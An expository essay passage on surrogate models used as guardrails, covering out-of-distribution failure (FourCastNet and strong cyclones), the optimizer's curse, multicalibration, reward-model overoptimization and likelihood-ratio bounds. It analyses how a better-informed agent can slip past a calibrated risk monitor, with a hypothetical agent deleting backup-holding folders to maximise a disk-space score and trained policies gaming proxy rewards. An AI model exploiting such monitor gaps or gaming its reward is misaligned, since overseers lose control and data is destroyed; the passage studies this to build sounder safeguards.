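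Kennedy and O'Hagan's proposal partly fixes this by adding a discrepancy term, a Gaussian process for the difference between the simulator and reality. Predictions inside the range become accurate and improve with more data. But for the machine, more observations below x = 4 don't improve predictions at x = 6, and predictions get worse further out. Far from the data, the Gaussian process returns to its assumed average of zero, which leaves only the simulator with its badly estimated β. The discrepancy term widens the prediction intervals, but O'Hagan warns that they may still be too narrow.

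The data can't resolve this because they are consistent with many ways of splitting the true output between the simulator and the discrepancy. For any value of β, some discrepancy curve makes the sum of the two fit perfectly. Two such pairs of β and discrepancy curve can give the same predictions everywhere between 0 and 4 but very different predictions at 20.

Knowing something about the discrepancy in advance does help. For the machine, someone who understands friction could specify that the discrepancy is zero at zero effort and grows more negative as effort increases. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true parameter only when they used realistic assumptions of this kind. Extrapolation requires even more knowledge, because someone must know how the discrepancy behaves where there are no observations, and nobody knew that for a suitcase-sized piece of foam hitting a shuttle wing.

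### A weather model trained without strong cyclones

A surrogate that learns from a huge amount of data might do better than a formula with one fitted constant, perhaps by learning the physics from mild cases and applying it to severe ones. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

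Sun and colleagues used FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats the step to forecast further. Models like this run at least ten thousand times faster than conventional weather simulations. The team trained one version on the full weather record from 1979 to 2015. For another, they removed every snapshot in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this roughly means every snapshot with a cyclone of Category 3 or above. That removed a quarter of the data, so they also trained a control version on a dataset of the same size that kept all the strong cyclones. They trained five copies of each version from different random starting points.

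The models were then tested on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa. The full and control versions forecast the storms' strengthening fairly well but underestimated it somewhat. The version trained without strong cyclones forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken toward the strengths it had trained on.

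A weather model trained without strong cyclones forecast Hurricane Lee in 2023 as a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and nothing in its output indicated a problem. Such an error is especially dangerous in a warning system. The usual accuracy scores didn't reveal it either, because the model was about as accurate as the version trained on all the data for global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of Category 5 storms.

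However, FourCastNet could sometimes generalize from one region to another. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data only for the Western Pacific, the model could still forecast some Category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from strong cyclones elsewhere. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific test storms, it did about as well as the version trained on all the data. A version trained without strong North Atlantic cyclones also did much better on Atlantic storms than the version trained without any strong cyclones. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines this kind of transfer for Dubai's 2024 rainfall, which was unprecedented there.

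The training data also contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as a Category 5 cyclone's, but these didn't help the model. Heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, whereas storms at higher latitudes draw their energy from temperature differences in the atmosphere, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two types. Whether a cyclone was in range therefore depended on whether the training data included strong storms that work the same way, not on whether it included similar pressures or storms in the same location.

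Sun and colleagues tested only one model, and a fairly old one, because repeated training is expensive. They conjecture that other AI weather models have the same weakness. Newer models are better at forecasting cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared several of them with the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts on 178 storms. The best AI model forecast the storm's position more accurately than the physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score from 2025. It still underestimated peak winds in the earlier part of the forecasts, while the physics-based system stayed closer to the reference.

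Better training data may remove much of that bias. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as the usual atmospheric data and predicts storm strength better than specialized regional models. But neither result repeats the experiment by Sun and colleagues, because nobody withheld the strong storms from training. The closest recent evidence is a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, cited by Chalumeau and colleagues, which found that physics-based models still beat AI on record-breaking extremes.

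### Detecting that an input is out of range

The *Columbia* engineers could tell without an automatic warning that foam 6 inches across was outside Crater's tested limits, because those limits were listed. Checking inputs against a list like this works well for a formula with a few inputs, each chosen because it matters.

When there are many inputs, checking each one against its tested range flags almost every new case, including ordinary ones. Suppose there are 99 test runs and a new case from the same source. For any one input, there is a 2% chance that the new case has the highest or lowest value of the 100 and so falls outside the tested range. With 10 independent inputs, the chance that at least one is outside rises to 18%. With 100 it is 87%, and with 1,000 it is practically certain.

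More test runs would lower the 2%, but a new case can also lie outside the sampled region even when each input is within its tested range. A prediction is strictly an interpolation only if the new case is a weighted average of the test cases, as 0.5 is of 0 and 1. When there are many inputs, a new case is almost never such an average.

For example, a surrogate might have 100 independent inputs, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squares of a typical case's inputs add up to about 100, so the case lies about 10 from the average case. Along the line from the average through a new case, the test cases' positions follow the same normal distribution as a single input, so the furthest of a million test cases reaches only about 5. The new case is at 10, so no weighted average of the test cases can reach it. It would take roughly 10²³ test cases before even one was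 likely to reach that far.

By this standard, every forecast FourCastNet makes is an extrapolation, because each input contains about 20 million numbers and the full training record has only about 54,000 snapshots. It still predicts ordinary weather well, because the pressure in one place is closely related to the pressure nearby, and real weather varies in far fewer than 20 million independent ways. Being outside the sampled region is too common, and too often harmless, to serve as a warning.

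A more useful warning measures how far a case is from the tested range. The Mahalanobis distance, which Bastos and O'Hagan used to check an emulator's errors, also works for inputs. It accounts for correlations, so it can flag an odd combination of values that are each ordinary. The threshold can be set using 99 logged cases that played no part in defining the distance. If the alarm goes off only when a new case is further away than all of them, a case from the same source has at most a 1% chance of triggering it. This limits false alarms but doesn't show what share of the dangerous cases the alarm will catch.

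That share can be low when only one of hundreds of inputs matters. With 1,000 independent inputs, the squared distance of an ordinary case from the average is about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. Moving a single input six standard deviations from its mean adds only about 35. About a fifth of ordinary cases have a squared distance above 1,035, so a threshold that tolerates few false alarms would miss the change. If Crater had had 995 additional, irrelevant inputs, this kind of check could have missed the size of the foam.

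The solution is to give more weight to the inputs that matter, but this requires knowing which ones matter. A Gaussian process uses its length-scales to weight the inputs, and it estimates those length-scales from runs inside the tested range. The cyclone experiment shows that a reasonable choice can easily fail. A check on the lowest pressure anywhere in the world would have passed the Category 5 storms, because storms outside the tropics had pressures just as low. A check on strong storms by location would have flagged all the Western Pacific ones, including the three that the model forecast well.

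Disagreement among surrogates is another common warning sign. Surrogates trained from different random starting points should agree where data are plentiful and may diverge elsewhere. For Hurricane Lee, Sun and colleagues ran five independently trained copies of the version without strong cyclones in its training data, each from 51 slightly different starting conditions. All 255 forecasts showed the storm weakening at first. The five copies had the same gap in their training data and extrapolated from the rest in the same way.

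These checks can only use recorded inputs. The small model on the server had no record of the backup disk inside the cache folder, so the command to delete that folder could be almost zero distance from hundreds of harmless commands in last year's log.

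## Why can a calibrated surrogate fail when a more capable system picks the action?

A surrogate can be calibrated over a large pool of possible commands and still be badly wrong about the one the agent runs, because of how the agent chose it. If the agent picks the command with the best forecast, it will tend to pick one whose forecast is too good by chance, an error that better statistics can correct. If the agent has information the surrogate lacks, its choice can also depend on what the forecast leaves out. A command can then look just like hundreds of harmless ones and still be far riskier than they were, and correcting the forecast requires the missing information.

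### The optimizer's curse

Suppose there are ten ways to upgrade a database, and each would take the company's website down for 20 minutes. The surrogate forecasts the downtime for each one, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The agent picks the upgrade with the shortest forecast. On average, that forecast is about 12 minutes with ten upgrades to choose from and about 4 minutes with 1,000, but the actual downtime is 20 minutes in both cases.

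*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, which on average equals that option's true value. The chosen option can't be better than the best one, so its estimate tends to be too high.

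If the options are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of s, the chosen estimate is too high by about 1.5s for 10 options, 3.2s for 1,000 and 4.9s for a million. The bias is smaller when the options really differ, because luck then decides the choice less often. For three options, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives an average overstatement of 0.85s when the options are equally good, 0.54s when their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07s when they are three apart. (The original paper had put the middle figure at only 0.22s, because of an error in the simulation.)

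Picking the luckiest forecast can defeat a guardrail, even though it does no harm in itself when all the upgrades are the same. Suppose the guardrail blocks any upgrade with a forecast above 15 minutes. It would block 84% of upgrades proposed at random. But if the agent proposes the upgrade with the lowest forecast out of ten, that upgrade gets through 82% of the time. With 1,000 to choose from, it almost always gets through.

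Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate toward what one would have expected before seeing it. If the true values have a mean of m and a standard deviation of τ, and everything is normally distributed, the adjusted estimate is

adjusted = m + τ² / (τ² + s²) × (raw − m)

In the example, the true downtimes don't vary, so τ is zero and every adjusted forecast is 20 minutes. If they instead varied with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the same as the errors, the shortest of 1,000 raw forecasts would average about minus 3 minutes, which is impossible for a downtime. The formula would move that halfway back to 20, giving 8.5 minutes, which is the average true downtime of the upgrade the agent would pick.

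The adjustment works for any number of options. An adjusted estimate is the average true value of all the options with the same evidence. If the agent chooses using only that evidence, it can't tell which of those options are better or worse than their estimates, so the options it picks are as good on average as estimated.

### Why good test results don't rule the curse out

Correct Bayesian estimates are hard to get because they require knowing how the true values vary and how the errors are distributed. People usually check instead that a model is accurate and calibrated on test data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that this check isn't enough.

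Their simplest example has a single input, t, between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises steadily from zero to 1, then drops sharply to zero at t = 1. If the drop begins at t = 0.99, a straight line fits almost perfectly, with a typical error of about 0.06. But the line is highest at t = 1, so an optimizer picks that input. The model predicts 0.995 there, and the true outcome is zero. More data wouldn't help, because the best possible straight line has the same flaw. A calibration check limited to the very highest predictions would catch this error, but with hundreds of inputs there are far too many corners of the input space to check.

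Bastani and colleagues also simulated the real problem of assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They generated the data so that no assignment could raise the overall employment rate. Then they trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used the models to assign another 1,000 among 43 locations, and used the same models to estimate the benefit. With the type of model used in an influential 2018 proposal, the estimated gain in employment was around 60%, even though the true gain was zero.

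Evaluating the assignments with models trained on resampled data didn't reliably remove the false gain. For one type of model it was just as large, and for another it shrank but stayed large. Such models pull their estimates for rare combinations of person and place toward simple patterns, so a retrained model repeats many of the same errors. These results don't prove that real matching schemes fail. Bastani and colleagues note that the team behind the 2018 proposal has since estimated its gains without relying on a model. But Bastani and colleagues also surveyed 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from optimized decisions, and 53 measured those gains with a model of the same kind as the one they optimized.

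In all these examples, the optimizer has no information beyond the model's predictions. Its search finds the model's errors because options that the model overrates look like good ones.

### When the chooser knows more than the surrogate

The earlier surrogate, which gives every command a 1% chance of destroying data, is calibrated if 10 of 1,000 possible commands would do so. Its forecasts are also correct Bayesian estimates, because nothing in its records distinguishes the harmful commands from the rest.

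An agent that can tell harmful commands from harmless ones might run only harmful commands, or none. The true risk of its chosen command is then 100% or 0%, but the forecast is 1% either way. In less extreme cases, if the agent is r times as likely to pick any given harmful command as any given harmless one, Bayes' rule gives the share of harmful commands among its picks as 0.01r / (0.01r + 0.99).

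| r | Share of chosen commands that are harmful |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91% |

The agent can pick a harmful command without aiming to cause harm. Suppose its developers score it on how many gigabytes it frees across all disks, and the ten harmful commands delete cache folders with backup disks attached inside them. Those folders hold the most data, so an agent that has seen the listings will choose them over other folders.

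Shrinking the estimates can't help here. The argument that made Bayesian estimates immune to selection assumed that the agent chose by looking only at the surrogate's evidence. Once the agent uses other evidence, its choice carries information about the outcome that the forecast doesn't include. A reviewer could treat the choice itself as evidence, as someone should when Deep Blue plays a strange move, but to do that it would need to know r. That depends on what the agent knows and what it is trying to do. (A limit on how much more often the agent picks any command than last year's agent did would also limit the damage, which is the idea behind likelihood-ratio guarantees.)

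More capability can also lead to better outcomes. A well-informed agent that is trying to protect the data has an r close to zero, so the 1% forecast is far too pessimistic. Calibration on the pool doesn't show which of these agents is picking the action.

### Calibration against choosers of limited power

Some of the information that a better-informed system exploits is already in the surrogate's own records. For example, the ten harmful commands might all name the same device, and the surrogate has never distinguished commands that name it. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed multicalibration, a stronger requirement that rules this out, because of a concern about fairness. A bank could assign everyone in a poor neighborhood the neighborhood's average chance of repaying a loan, and its predictions would be calibrated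 but would hide the people who were sure to repay.

A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is calibrated, to within some tolerance α, inside every group. The collection can be huge, and its groups can overlap. For example, it might contain every group of commands defined by a combination of four recorded attributes. If an agent's rule for choosing commands corresponds to one of these groups, the forecasts remain calibrated on the commands the agent chooses.

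To build such a predictor, one can start by forecasting a 1% chance of harm for every command, then look for a group in which commands with the same forecast do harm noticeably more or less often than predicted. One then corrects those forecasts and repeats the search. Each correction reduces the average squared error by at least a fixed amount, so the process has to end.

The guarantee only covers groups above a minimum size, and its tolerance, α, is absolute. With α = 0.1, the surrogate could meet the guarantee while forecasting 1% for a group in which 10% of commands do harm. For risks of about 1%, α would need to be around 0.005. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor exists whose size is at most proportional to 1/α⁴, a factor of 1.6 billion at that tolerance. A much smaller predictor might be enough in practice, but their theorem doesn't guarantee it.

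*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) considers how a forecast looks to observers with different amounts of computing power. Suppose half of all cases are certain to end badly and half are certain to end well, but no observer with realistic computing power can tell which are which. The best feasible forecast is 50% for every case. If someone replaced the real outcomes with coin flips, no such observer would notice. A more powerful observer who can tell the cases apart would see that the forecast is wrong in every case.

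Dwork and colleagues define outcome indistinguishability using tests that receive a randomly drawn case with either its real outcome or a fake one generated from the predictor's stated probability. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable if, for every test in a specified class, the probability of outputting "yes" differs by at most ε between the real and fake outcomes. They show that when the tests take the case, the outcome and the forecast as input, this is essentially equivalent to multicalibration.

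This also limits the forecast error on the commands an agent chooses, provided the class includes the test that outputs "yes" when the agent would choose the command and the command does harm. Among chosen commands, the real rate of harm then differs from the average forecast by at most ε divided by the share of commands the agent would choose. An agent that would choose 1% of commands could push the harm rate 10 percentage points above the forecast even when ε is 0.001. Limiting that gap to one percentage point requires an ε of 0.0001.

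The main obstacle to using a small surrogate is that a small ε can require a very large predictor. Dwork and colleagues construct a predictor whose size is proportional to the size of the largest test divided by ε². With ε at 0.0001, that is 100 million times the size of the test, up to a constant, and the test has to include the agent's own rule for choosing actions. Better constructions might reduce this factor, but they can't make a small surrogate sufficient in every case. If harm follows a rule that only a large model can compute, and the agent computes it, the surrogate has to be able to compute it too.

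The problem is worse if the agent can query the surrogate freely, for example by rewording a command until the predicted risk drops. The predictor in Dwork and colleagues' construction then grows as the number of queries raised to a power of about 1/ε². They prove, under plausible assumptions from complexity theory, that no general method can avoid very rapid growth if an observer can make such queries or read the predictor's code.

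Even with unlimited computing power, multicalibration only protects against choices based on what the surrogate has on record. That record never included the listing that revealed the attached backup disk, so no group of recorded commands corresponds to "folders with a backup disk inside."

### Reward models as surrogates for human judgment

The best experimental evidence on selection comes from reward models. People compare pairs of a language model's responses, and developers train a reward model on the comparisons to predict which responses people will prefer. The language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If this training goes too far, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse, which is called overoptimization. Lambert's lecture slides on this kind of training describe overoptimization as the recurring pattern in training runs.

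Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models that are tiny by today's standards. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because asking people about every response would have cost too much. They treated its scores as the truth and trained surrogates with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to imitate it. They applied selection pressure in part through best-of-n, generating n responses and keeping the one that the surrogate scored highest. This moves the policy away from the reference policy by a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

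The true score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain under best-of-n closely followed

gain = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b depend on the surrogate. The gain peaks at d = a/2b, and larger surrogates had a smaller b, so the decline was gentler. The team settled on this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

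The optimizer's curse can't explain the falling part of the curve. If the surrogate's score were the true score plus independent normal errors, responses with higher scores would always be better on average, though by less than the scores suggest. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike any in the surrogate's training data. For example, a surrogate might learn that longer answers are better, then give high scores to answers that are far too long.

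Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy didn't overoptimize more. Its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the surrogate's score and the true score was nearly the same. But neither policy was deliberately looking for flaws in the surrogate, so the result doesn't rule out that a more capable chooser is more dangerous. Gao and colleagues say their models weren't powerful enough to look for flaws deliberately, and warn that their scaling laws might break down for models that are.

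### How much true gain the data can support

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found a clean rule for how the amount of comparison data matters, which Gao and colleagues had not. The reference scorer was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the surrogates had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the reference scorer judged them in pairs, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons.

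They trained surrogates on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested each one on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt. For each surrogate, they tried best-of-n selection at many values of n and recorded the highest true gain. As the number of comparisons, M, increased, this gain tracked √(log M) almost exactly. The formula explained 99.2% of the variation across ten training sizes for the smallest surrogate and 97% to 99% for the larger ones. It still explained about 95% to 96% when random noise had flipped a third of the comparisons. Results were similar when they gave higher-scoring responses more weight instead of keeping only the best one.

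The exact shape is less certain than it appears from these numbers. Plain log M fits the smallest surrogate about as well, with 99.0%, because the two curves have almost the same shape over this range. The data do rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. More data helps, but very slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gain. In their model, the true scores of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and any given response is a sensible candidate for a fraction p of prompts. A policy with a KL divergence of at most K from the reference policy, which chooses using only M comparisons, can then improve the average true score by at most

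σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The two terms inside the minimum come from separate arguments.

The K term reflects how far the policy moves from the reference policy. The reference policy in this model picks responses without regard to their true scores, so its scores are normally distributed and very high ones are exponentially rare. Moving probability toward rare responses increases the KL divergence. A standard inequality shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t. Choosing t to minimize this bound gives σ√(2K).

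The other term depends on how much information the comparisons provide. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The policy has no information about any other response, so it can expect only an average score from one. About 2pM of the compared responses are sensible candidates for a given prompt. The best of N normally distributed scores is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The extra 1 inside the logarithm accounts for the option of picking a response with no data.

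For example, if M is 300,000 and p is 0.01, the logarithm is 8.7 and the limit is about 4.2σ. Doubling the number of comparisons raises it only to 4.3σ. A policy held to a KL divergence of 2 can gain at most 2σ, however much data there is. Moving the policy past a KL divergence of 8.7 from the reference policy, roughly that of best-of-16,000, can't raise the limit and exposes the policy to more of the surrogate's errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the allowed divergence in step with log(pM).

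This is an upper bound on benefit, but a guardrail needs an upper bound on harm. The argument for the K term also works in reverse and limits the average loss to σ√(2K), but only if K accounts for everything the policy's choice depends on. The proof assumes that the policy has no information about true scores beyond the comparisons, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that has seen the backup disk.

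The experiment has the same gap because its chooser selected only on the surrogate's score. It tests what happens when someone optimizes an imperfect surrogate, not when the chooser knows more. The 70-billion-parameter model also stood in for people throughout, and nobody trained a policy against the surrogates. The true scores weren't normally distributed, though the predicted pattern still held. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the true scores, which a developer relying on a surrogate doesn't have.

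### Five outputs, and the case for moderate selection

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a model small enough to calculate exactly, in which a system has five possible outputs.

| Output | How often it occurs | True value | Surrogate's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
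| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The surrogate looks excellent in an ordinary test. Its average score is 0.30, and the average true value is 0.31. It ranks the three common outputs correctly and makes large errors only on two rare ones. The results under best-of-n selection are below.

| n | Average surrogate score | Average true value | How often output e is chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.5% |
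| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 3.9% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 99% |

At first, selection mostly replaces the worthless output a with b and c, and the true value more than doubles, peaking at n = 8. After that, the candidates are increasingly likely to include a d or an e, and the true value falls toward 0.10. By about n = 87, it is lower than it would be with no selection, even though the surrogate's score has risen at every step.

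The shape of the curve depends on where the errors are. If a surrogate overrates every output by the same amount, selecting on it is harmless because the ranking is still correct. Wahi also considers a surrogate that gives the worthless but common output a score of 0.90. Selecting on that surrogate lowers the average true value from 0.31 to 0.18 with just two candidates. But its average score on ordinary outputs is 0.75, so even a crude test would reveal the problem. The surrogate with rare errors is more dangerous because its errors are harder to detect.

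These results suggest that, despite the worries about selection, a moderate amount of it on an imperfect surrogate usually helps. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true score rose before it fell. With independent normal errors, it never falls. Even in the upgrade example with varying downtimes, picking the shortest of 1,000 forecasts cut the true average from 20 minutes to 8.5. Refusing to use a surrogate because of the optimizer's curse would mean giving up a large benefit to avoid an overstatement that shrinkage can correct.

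I think the reply is right about averages, as long as the chooser has no relevant knowledge of its own and someone can tell when to stop selecting. The right stopping point is hard to find because the surrogate's score keeps rising after true results peak. Stopping in time requires either an independent measurement of true results or a cautious limit on selection set in advance.

The reply is much weaker when the concern is a rare disaster. Suppose output e is a command that wipes a disk. At n = 8, the average true value is at its highest, but the system chooses e 3.9% of the time instead of 0.5%. Someone tracking only the average would see the system's best result while it wiped disks almost eight times as often.

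## Which guarantees carry over from tested actions to actions chosen by a new policy?

Selecting the best of eight outputs raised the share of disk-wiping outputs from 0.5% to 3.9%. No scoring rule could have raised it above 4%, because picking one of eight draws can make an output at most eight times as likely as before. This limit depends only on how much the new policy differs from the tested one, so it holds regardless of how good the surrogate is or what the chooser knows.

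### Two elementary bounds

Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the reference policy, q(a) its probability under the new policy, and h(a) the average harm it does, which is never negative. The expected harm under the new policy is

Σ q(a) h(a) = Σ p(a) × [q(a)/p(a)] × h(a)

The part in square brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it never exceeds B, the sum is at most B × Σ p(a) h(a), which is B times the harm level found in testing.

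The likelihood ratios for the three commands that the server's agent used when the disk filled up were 0.56, 3.3 and 20. If half of all partition resizes lose data and the other two commands never do, last year's agent lost data with 0.5% of its commands. This year's agent can therefore lose data with at most 20 × 0.5%, or 10%, of its commands. Its actual rate equals this bound because partition resizing, which causes all the data loss, has the highest ratio.

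The bound holds even if the agent knows far more than anyone checking it. If 1% of last year's commands destroyed data, and no command may become more than 10 times as likely, then at most 10% of the new agent's commands will destroy data, even if it can easily recognize the harmful ones. But the ratio of new to old probability must be calculated using everything the agent's choice depends on. Suppose 1% of cache folders have a backup disk attached, and the new agent deletes as many folders as the old one but picks only those. The ratio calculated from the command log for "delete a cache folder" is 1, while the ratio for deleting a folder with a disk attached is 100.

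The other bound concerns the surrogate's error. Let e be its root-mean-square error on the tested actions. The mean absolute error under the new policy is the reference policy's average of the likelihood ratio times the absolute error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares, so

mean absolute error under the new policy ≤ e × √(1 + χ²)

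where χ² = Σ q(a)²/p(a) − 1 is the chi-squared divergence. It is zero when the policies are identical, and like the KL divergence it grows as they move apart.

For the server, χ² is about 4.3, so this year's mean error is at most about 2.3 times last year's root-mean-square error. A surrogate that always predicts no data loss has a root-mean-square error of √0.005, or 0.071, on last year's commands, so its mean error this year is at most 16%. The actual figure is 10%. This bound is looser than the first but less sensitive to a single extreme ratio. Suppose this year's agent also runs, one time in a thousand, a command that last year's agent ran one time in a million. B then rises from 20 to 1,000, but the factor of 2.3 rises only to 2.5.

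Developers who train language models usually limit the KL divergence, which gives a weaker guarantee against rare harms. Suppose one kind of harmful command made up 0.1% of last year's commands. If no ratio exceeds 20, its share this year is at most 2%. If we know only that χ² is 4.3, the upper limit is about 7%, and if we know only that the KL divergence is 0.67, as it is for these two policies, the upper limit is about 16%.

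### Taking the best-scored of n actions

Suppose 0.1% of the actions the reference policy proposes are harmful, and the surrogate gives those actions its highest scores. The chooser draws n actions from the reference policy and takes the one with the highest score. It takes a harmful action whenever at least one of the n draws is harmful, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chooser can only select an action it has drawn, and the chance of drawing an action at least once in n tries is at most n times the chance of drawing it in one try, so B is n. If no two actions tie, 1 + χ² equals n²/(2n − 1). The last column below applies the chi-squared bound to a surrogate that predicts no harm from any action.

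| n | Actual rate of harm | Likelihood-ratio bound | Chi-squared bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1% | 7% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 100% | 71% |

At n = 1,000, the likelihood-ratio bound guarantees nothing, because it allows any rate of harm up to 100%. A tighter bound wouldn't help much, because the actual rate is 63% and no valid upper bound can be lower than that.

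If the company tests 3,000 randomly drawn actions and all turn out harmless, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm among such actions is below 0.1%. To keep the rate of harm below 1% at n = 1,000, it would need a tested rate below 0.001%, which takes about 300,000 harmless tests in a row.

### A guarantee for a surrogate that correlates with the truth

These bounds limit harm and error, but someone who selects on a surrogate's score also wants to know whether the true result will improve. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a lower limit on the improvement. They call the surrogate's score a proxy reward, R̃, and the true objective the true reward, R. The proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, with r above zero, over the situations and actions that a base policy visits. (The base policy is what the earlier sections called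 the reference policy.) Their theorem then states that

[J(π, R) − J(π_base, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × ( [J(π, R̃) − J(π_base, R̃)] / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) × χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base)) )

Here J(π, R) is the average reward that policy π earns, and σ_R and σ_R̃ are the standard deviations of R and R̃ under the base policy. The occupancy measure μ_π records how often π visits each combination of situation and action, with later steps counting for less. The theorem requires the base policy to have some chance of reaching every combination that the new policy reaches.

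The inequality is easier to follow when both rewards are measured in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a leftover that is uncorrelated with the true reward. The leftover averages zero under the base policy and, by the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument, at most √χ² under the new one. Any gain in the proxy beyond √(1 − r²) · √χ² must therefore come from the true reward.

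Wahi's five-output example shows how much this guarantees. Its surrogate correlates at 0.93 with the true value, and the true value averages 0.31 without selection.

| n | Guaranteed average true value | Actual average true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | at least 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 100 | at least 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | at least −0.80 | 0.10 |

At n = 8 the theorem proves that selection helps, and its bound is close to the actual figure. At n = 100 it no longer rules out a loss, and selection does cause a small one. At n = 1,000 the bound is useless because no output is worth less than zero. Someone could compute the middle column from the surrogate's scores and the true values of ordinary outputs, without checking any selected output, so they could use the theorem to decide to stop well before n = 100. But the theorem covers only the average, so they couldn't use it to foresee the disk-wiping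 output.

Agents take many actions in a row, so small changes at each step can compound. If each of 100 commands is at most 1.1 times as likely under the new policy, the whole session can be 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, times as likely. This is why the theorem compares the situations that two policies reach, not just their choices in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no limit on the choices alone can give such a guarantee. In their simulation of diabetes patients, for example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step leads to blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

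They trained policies on proxy rewards in five settings. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true objective was short commutes. The policy trained without limits made self-driving cars block the on-ramps, which sped up highway traffic but kept other cars from joining it. In the insulin simulator, the proxy prioritized saving money on insulin. The table gives true rewards in thousands, where higher is better.

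| Policy | Traffic | Insulin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy without limits | −57.4 | −599 |
| With a χ² penalty on choices | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| With a χ² penalty on situations and choices | −1.15 | −47.6 |

These results are encouraging, but they use the best penalty strength for each method, and finding it required the true reward. A separate network also estimated the divergence during training, so the trained policies have no certified bound. For a language model trained on a reward model, the chi-squared penalty did slightly better than the usual KL penalty (16.94 against 16.81), but the KL results varied by more than that between training runs.

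### Conformal prediction when the model helps choose the input

Split conformal prediction puts an interval around each forecast, such as plus or minus the 95th smallest of 99 logged errors. If a new command comes from the same source as the logged ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, which puts the actual outcome inside the interval.

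When a new policy chooses the command, the ranks are no longer equally likely. If the command doesn't otherwise depend on the logged data, weighting each logged error by its command's likelihood ratio corrects for this. The new command also gets a weight, and because its error is unknown, the method treats that error as infinite. Suppose the 99 logged commands have an average ratio of 1 and the new one has a ratio of 20. The new command then has 20/119, or 17%, of the total weight. That is more than 5%, so the 95% interval is infinite. Making it finite would take about 380 logged commands.

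In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) dealt with a harder case, in which the input depends on the same data as the model. For example, a protein engineer measures the fitness of some proteins, such as how brightly they glow, fits a model to the measurements, and uses it to design a protein with a higher predicted fitness. The designed protein comes from a different distribution than the measured ones, and its distribution depends on the measurements. The researchers call this feedback covariate shift.

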